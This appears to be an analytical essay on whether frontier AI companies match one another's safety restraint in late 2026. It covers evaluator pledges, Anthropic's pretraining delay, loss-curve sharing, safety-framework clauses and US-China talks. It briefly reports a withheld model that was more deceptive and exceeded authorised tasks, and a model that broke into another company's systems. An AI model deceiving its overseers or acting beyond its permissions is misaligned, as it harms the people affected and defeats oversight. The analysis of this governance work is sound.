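A voluntary accord carries no fines, so a signatory that backs out loses only some reputation. This pledge to appoint an evaluator is at least easier to check than a promise to be careful, because anyone can find out whether a company has appointed one. It is harder to find out how much the evaluator may examine, and a reluctant company could satisfy the pledge with a contract that allows little access.

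### New models and a shelved one

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture the same day. The two plans are compatible, since evaluators do not limit how fast a company develops its models, and Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting progress. But if the report is right, Anthropic responded to a rival's stronger product by competing with it. We would expect this of a company that fears falling behind, although the race experiment provides only weak evidence that falling behind makes people more reckless.

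On 28 September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to Reuters. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised.

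OpenAI's decision was costly and public, and it came soon after Anthropic's commitment. Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), a newsletter article, calls it one of the clearest recent examples of a company slowing down because it could not trust a model's behaviour. If that explanation is right, reciprocity had little to do with the decision. After one of its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI had strong selfish reasons not to sell a model that exceeded its instructions, whatever Anthropic was doing.

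Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, so OpenAI's customers waited only a few weeks longer than planned for an improved model. These releases are weak evidence against pacing, because developers spend months on a model before releasing it and probably did much of the work on both before September. A company's decision about its next training run is a better test of whether it is pacing itself.

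### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei disclosed such a decision in a second essay. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage. Anthropic wants the time mainly to protect the model's weights, the file of numbers a thief would need to copy the model, and to improve its alignment.

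Amodei says Anthropic acted in advance this time, without an accident of its own to react to, and would wait longer if necessary (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He calls the six-week training delay very substantial because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the gap is three months, the delay uses up about half of it.

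Anthropic also announced an experimental waiting period to slow recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much these measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median estimates.

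| Measure | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay of one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |

The last row shows the waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose on every company. The estimates for both waiting periods assume that companies keep to them the whole time AI is taking over AI research. Lifland thinks the figure for the training delay is slightly too low.

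The delay postpones the danger by only a few days because research continues while the training run waits. When Anthropic starts the run in January, it will have six more weeks of ideas to use. If those ideas make up most of the lost time, the delay sets Anthropic back by less than six weeks. If they don't, Anthropic loses ground to competitors that carry on, but either way the danger is hardly postponed and a rival has little restraint to match.

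Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is nearly speechless at how inadequate he finds the 14-day wait. He supposes for argument's sake that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the most dangerous systems, so the waits would total at most 84 days. The forecasters' estimates are lower still, presumably because Anthropic can keep using its older models for research during each wait.

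Even so, the training delay is the best example in this period of a first move that required a sacrifice. Anthropic acted alone, though no accident had forced it to act, and it told its rivals what it had done. The evidence for the delay comes from Amodei himself, although METR's staff would be well placed to confirm it.

No rival had matched the delay by 5 December, but it was too early to expect one to. OpenAI took about two months to turn Altman's promise on evaluators into agreements, and postponing a training run is more expensive. Leaders in the laboratory experiments got replies within the same round.

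### Limits on capability and the exchange of loss curves

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved.

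*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This was an offer to cooperate, but OpenAI had not yet given anything up. It was probably not a reply to Anthropic's delay, unless OpenAI had known about it beforehand.

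Companies can only keep to a shared limit if they can measure how close they are to it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. For each small piece of text, the model assigns a probability p to the piece that actually comes next. The loss is the average of −ln(p), and a related figure, perplexity, is

perplexity = e^loss

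Pachocki proposed that each company commit not to train a model past an agreed level until that company could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

Pachocki published OpenAI's loss figures, going back to GPT-3.5, on 22 November. Twelve days later Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He notes that developers rarely share this kind of data and describes his article as "responding in kind".

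This is the clearest case of reciprocity between AI companies in the period. Kaplan said which act he was responding to, shared the same kind of information in return, and published it without being forced to by an accident or a law. Anthropic's sacrifice was modest, however. It gave its competitors some insight into its progress but did not delay or restrict any of its work.

Anthropic had also published three measures of its internal pace earlier, in September: how much of its AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents them as a way for the public to track AI development. OpenAI's loss figures might have been a response to this disclosure, but they measure something different.

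Kaplan also doubts that loss would work well as a limit, because it covers only pretraining and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve scientific problems. A limit on loss alone would therefore encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and he thinks they could easily game it. The two companies agreed to share a measurement but disagreed about how to use it.

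Sharing measurements of capability also carries the danger, familiar from Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, that close rivals will cut safety to get ahead.

### Other reasons for the same behaviour

Accidents explain the August pauses well and the September statements fairly well. Amodei says he changed his mind partly because of the Hugging Face breach and partly because he had seen faster progress since the summer. He argued that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it. If the others took that advice, they would all become more careful at the same time without responding to one another.

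Staff pressure is another shared cause. ABC News reports that the executives' agreement in September came after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology. Siddiqui mentions resignations and warnings from former researchers in explaining OpenAI's more cautious tone. These companies recruit from the same small group of specialists, so when many of them want a slower pace, each company has a reason to slow down, even if it expects nothing in return from its competitors.

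Pressure from Congress is more relevant to November than to September. Democrats won control of both houses in the November elections, and Lotz describes growing calls for new restrictions on AI. Amodei's second essay outlines federal legislation, and OpenAI published its proposal for common limits on the same day. Both companies had reason to influence the coming laws, which could explain the shared date better than one company reacting to the other.

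The companies' plans to sell shares to the public could have encouraged or discouraged restraint, because investors dislike scandals but also want growth. Anthropic disclosed its training delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the offering. OpenAI said in September that it would not go public that year while it continued its safety work. If this was restraint, Anthropic did not match it.

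Some critics think Anthropic's calls for caution are a way of gaining an advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear-mongering to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry or a company within it bends regulation to its own benefit. For example, if a rule required expensive evaluators, Anthropic could afford them more easily than a small competitor could. A rule that slowed everyone equally would preserve the leader's position.

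The charge is hard to dismiss for Anthropic's legislative proposals, because a sincere company and a cynical one could make the same proposals. It fits the training delay less well. A company that only wanted to burden its competitors would have no reason to hold itself back before a rule required it to, unless it thought a modest sacrifice might help it win the rules it wanted.

### The race to the top

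Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, offers a theory of why rivals would follow Anthropic that relies very little on goodwill. He calls it a "race to the top". When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

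In the terms used for technology races, Amodei is claiming that safety efforts are strategic complements. Once one company adopts a good practice, its rivals lose recruits unless they adopt it too, so matching it is in their own interest. The evidence is his own account of many hiring conversations. The claim is plausible for an industry that depends on a few specialists, but it would be more convincing if a competitor confirmed it.

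If the theory is right, companies should match the practices that recruits can see and care about. Embedded evaluators are such a practice, and OpenAI followed. A training delay is less likely to spread this way, because many researchers also want to work with the most capable models, which a company that keeps training can offer.

Amodei admits that the leading company has the most influence over others but also speeds up the whole field by staying ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes this his main objection. He argues that Anthropic leads its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that its best practices are still far from adequate. He therefore thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit even if every company matched Anthropic.

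### What company policies promise if a rival moves

Some companies have stated in advance in their safety frameworks how they would respond to others, as subjects do in the strategy method. In these documents, companies commit to particular safeguards as their models become more capable.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI says it might lower its own requirements if another developer released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm that this had happened and judge that lowering them did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, and it promises to keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

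Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stand at 10 on some scale and it finds that a rival's stand at 6. The clause would let OpenAI drop to 7 but not to 5. OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two, so a rival with the same clause would have no reason to go below 6. If both companies had accurate information, safeguards would therefore fall but not collapse.

Misjudging how careful a rival is could make both companies less careful. If both are at 10 and each thinks the other is at 8, each could drop to 9 while believing it was still the more careful one. If they kept underestimating each other by a fifth, this could happen several times. The requirement for rigorous confirmation protects against such a spiral, and embedded evaluators could help provide that confirmation.

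In an appendix to Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to "delay AI development and deployment as needed" when it lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, but only until it has used up its lead over rivals. A company two months ahead would therefore have to wait up to two months, and a company level with its rivals would not have to wait at all. Similarly, in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the leader can add only as much extra safety as its lead allows.

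The promise is therefore weakest when the race is closest. It also gives a trailing company little reason to slow down, because catching up with Anthropic would release Anthropic from its obligation. When Anthropic adopted the new version in February 2026, Time reported that the company had also committed to matching or surpassing its competitors' safety efforts. That commitment is closer to conditional cooperation.

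Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Like OpenAI, it reserved the right to do less if others did too little. A developer deciding whether to go first would learn more from a rival's promise to raise its own safeguards in response, and Anthropic's commitment to match comes closest to that.

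### The United States and China

In September 2026, around a Chinese state visit to Washington, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes in a footnote. If an AI system in one country accidentally attacked networks in the other, officials could use the line to explain, which would reduce the danger of retaliation. But a hotline benefits both countries and requires very little of them, so these steps don't show whether either would reciprocate a sacrifice by the other.

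Amodei accepts a slowdown only within limits set by competition with China. He opposes stopping AI development partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first, and he estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a six-week delay by all US companies would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead.

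He also wants to keep US export controls on advanced chips, which would help preserve the lead and so leave more time for safety work. Chinese officials could easily see this as an American plan to slow down only as much as the US can without losing. They would have little reason to reciprocate a pause designed to leave them behind.

Amodei hopes for agreements with China and ranks them by difficulty. According to ABC News's summary of his first essay, the easiest would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Agreeing on tests before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for self-improving AI would be harder still. He compares the speed limit with Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country able to deter the other.

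Lifland and his colleagues think this order of priorities leaves too much until last, because reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead could cover. They want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China raced ahead regardless, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. This is conditional cooperation that starts with a sacrifice by the United States. The US government has not tried it, and in September President Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown.

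Chinese officials and Communist Party writers expressed more concern about AI in November. On 3 November the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. The same month an essay from Qiushi, the party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

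These statements make it harder to argue that China's leaders do not take the danger seriously. They are not evidence that China reciprocates, because Washington had not slowed its own developers, so Beijing had no restraint to reciprocate. Chinese officials had also heard about the summer's accidents, and they have their own reasons to want control over powerful AI. If the new standards require Chinese developers to hold back unsafe models, American companies will have a real sacrifice to respond to, but as of November Beijing had only said that it would write the standards.
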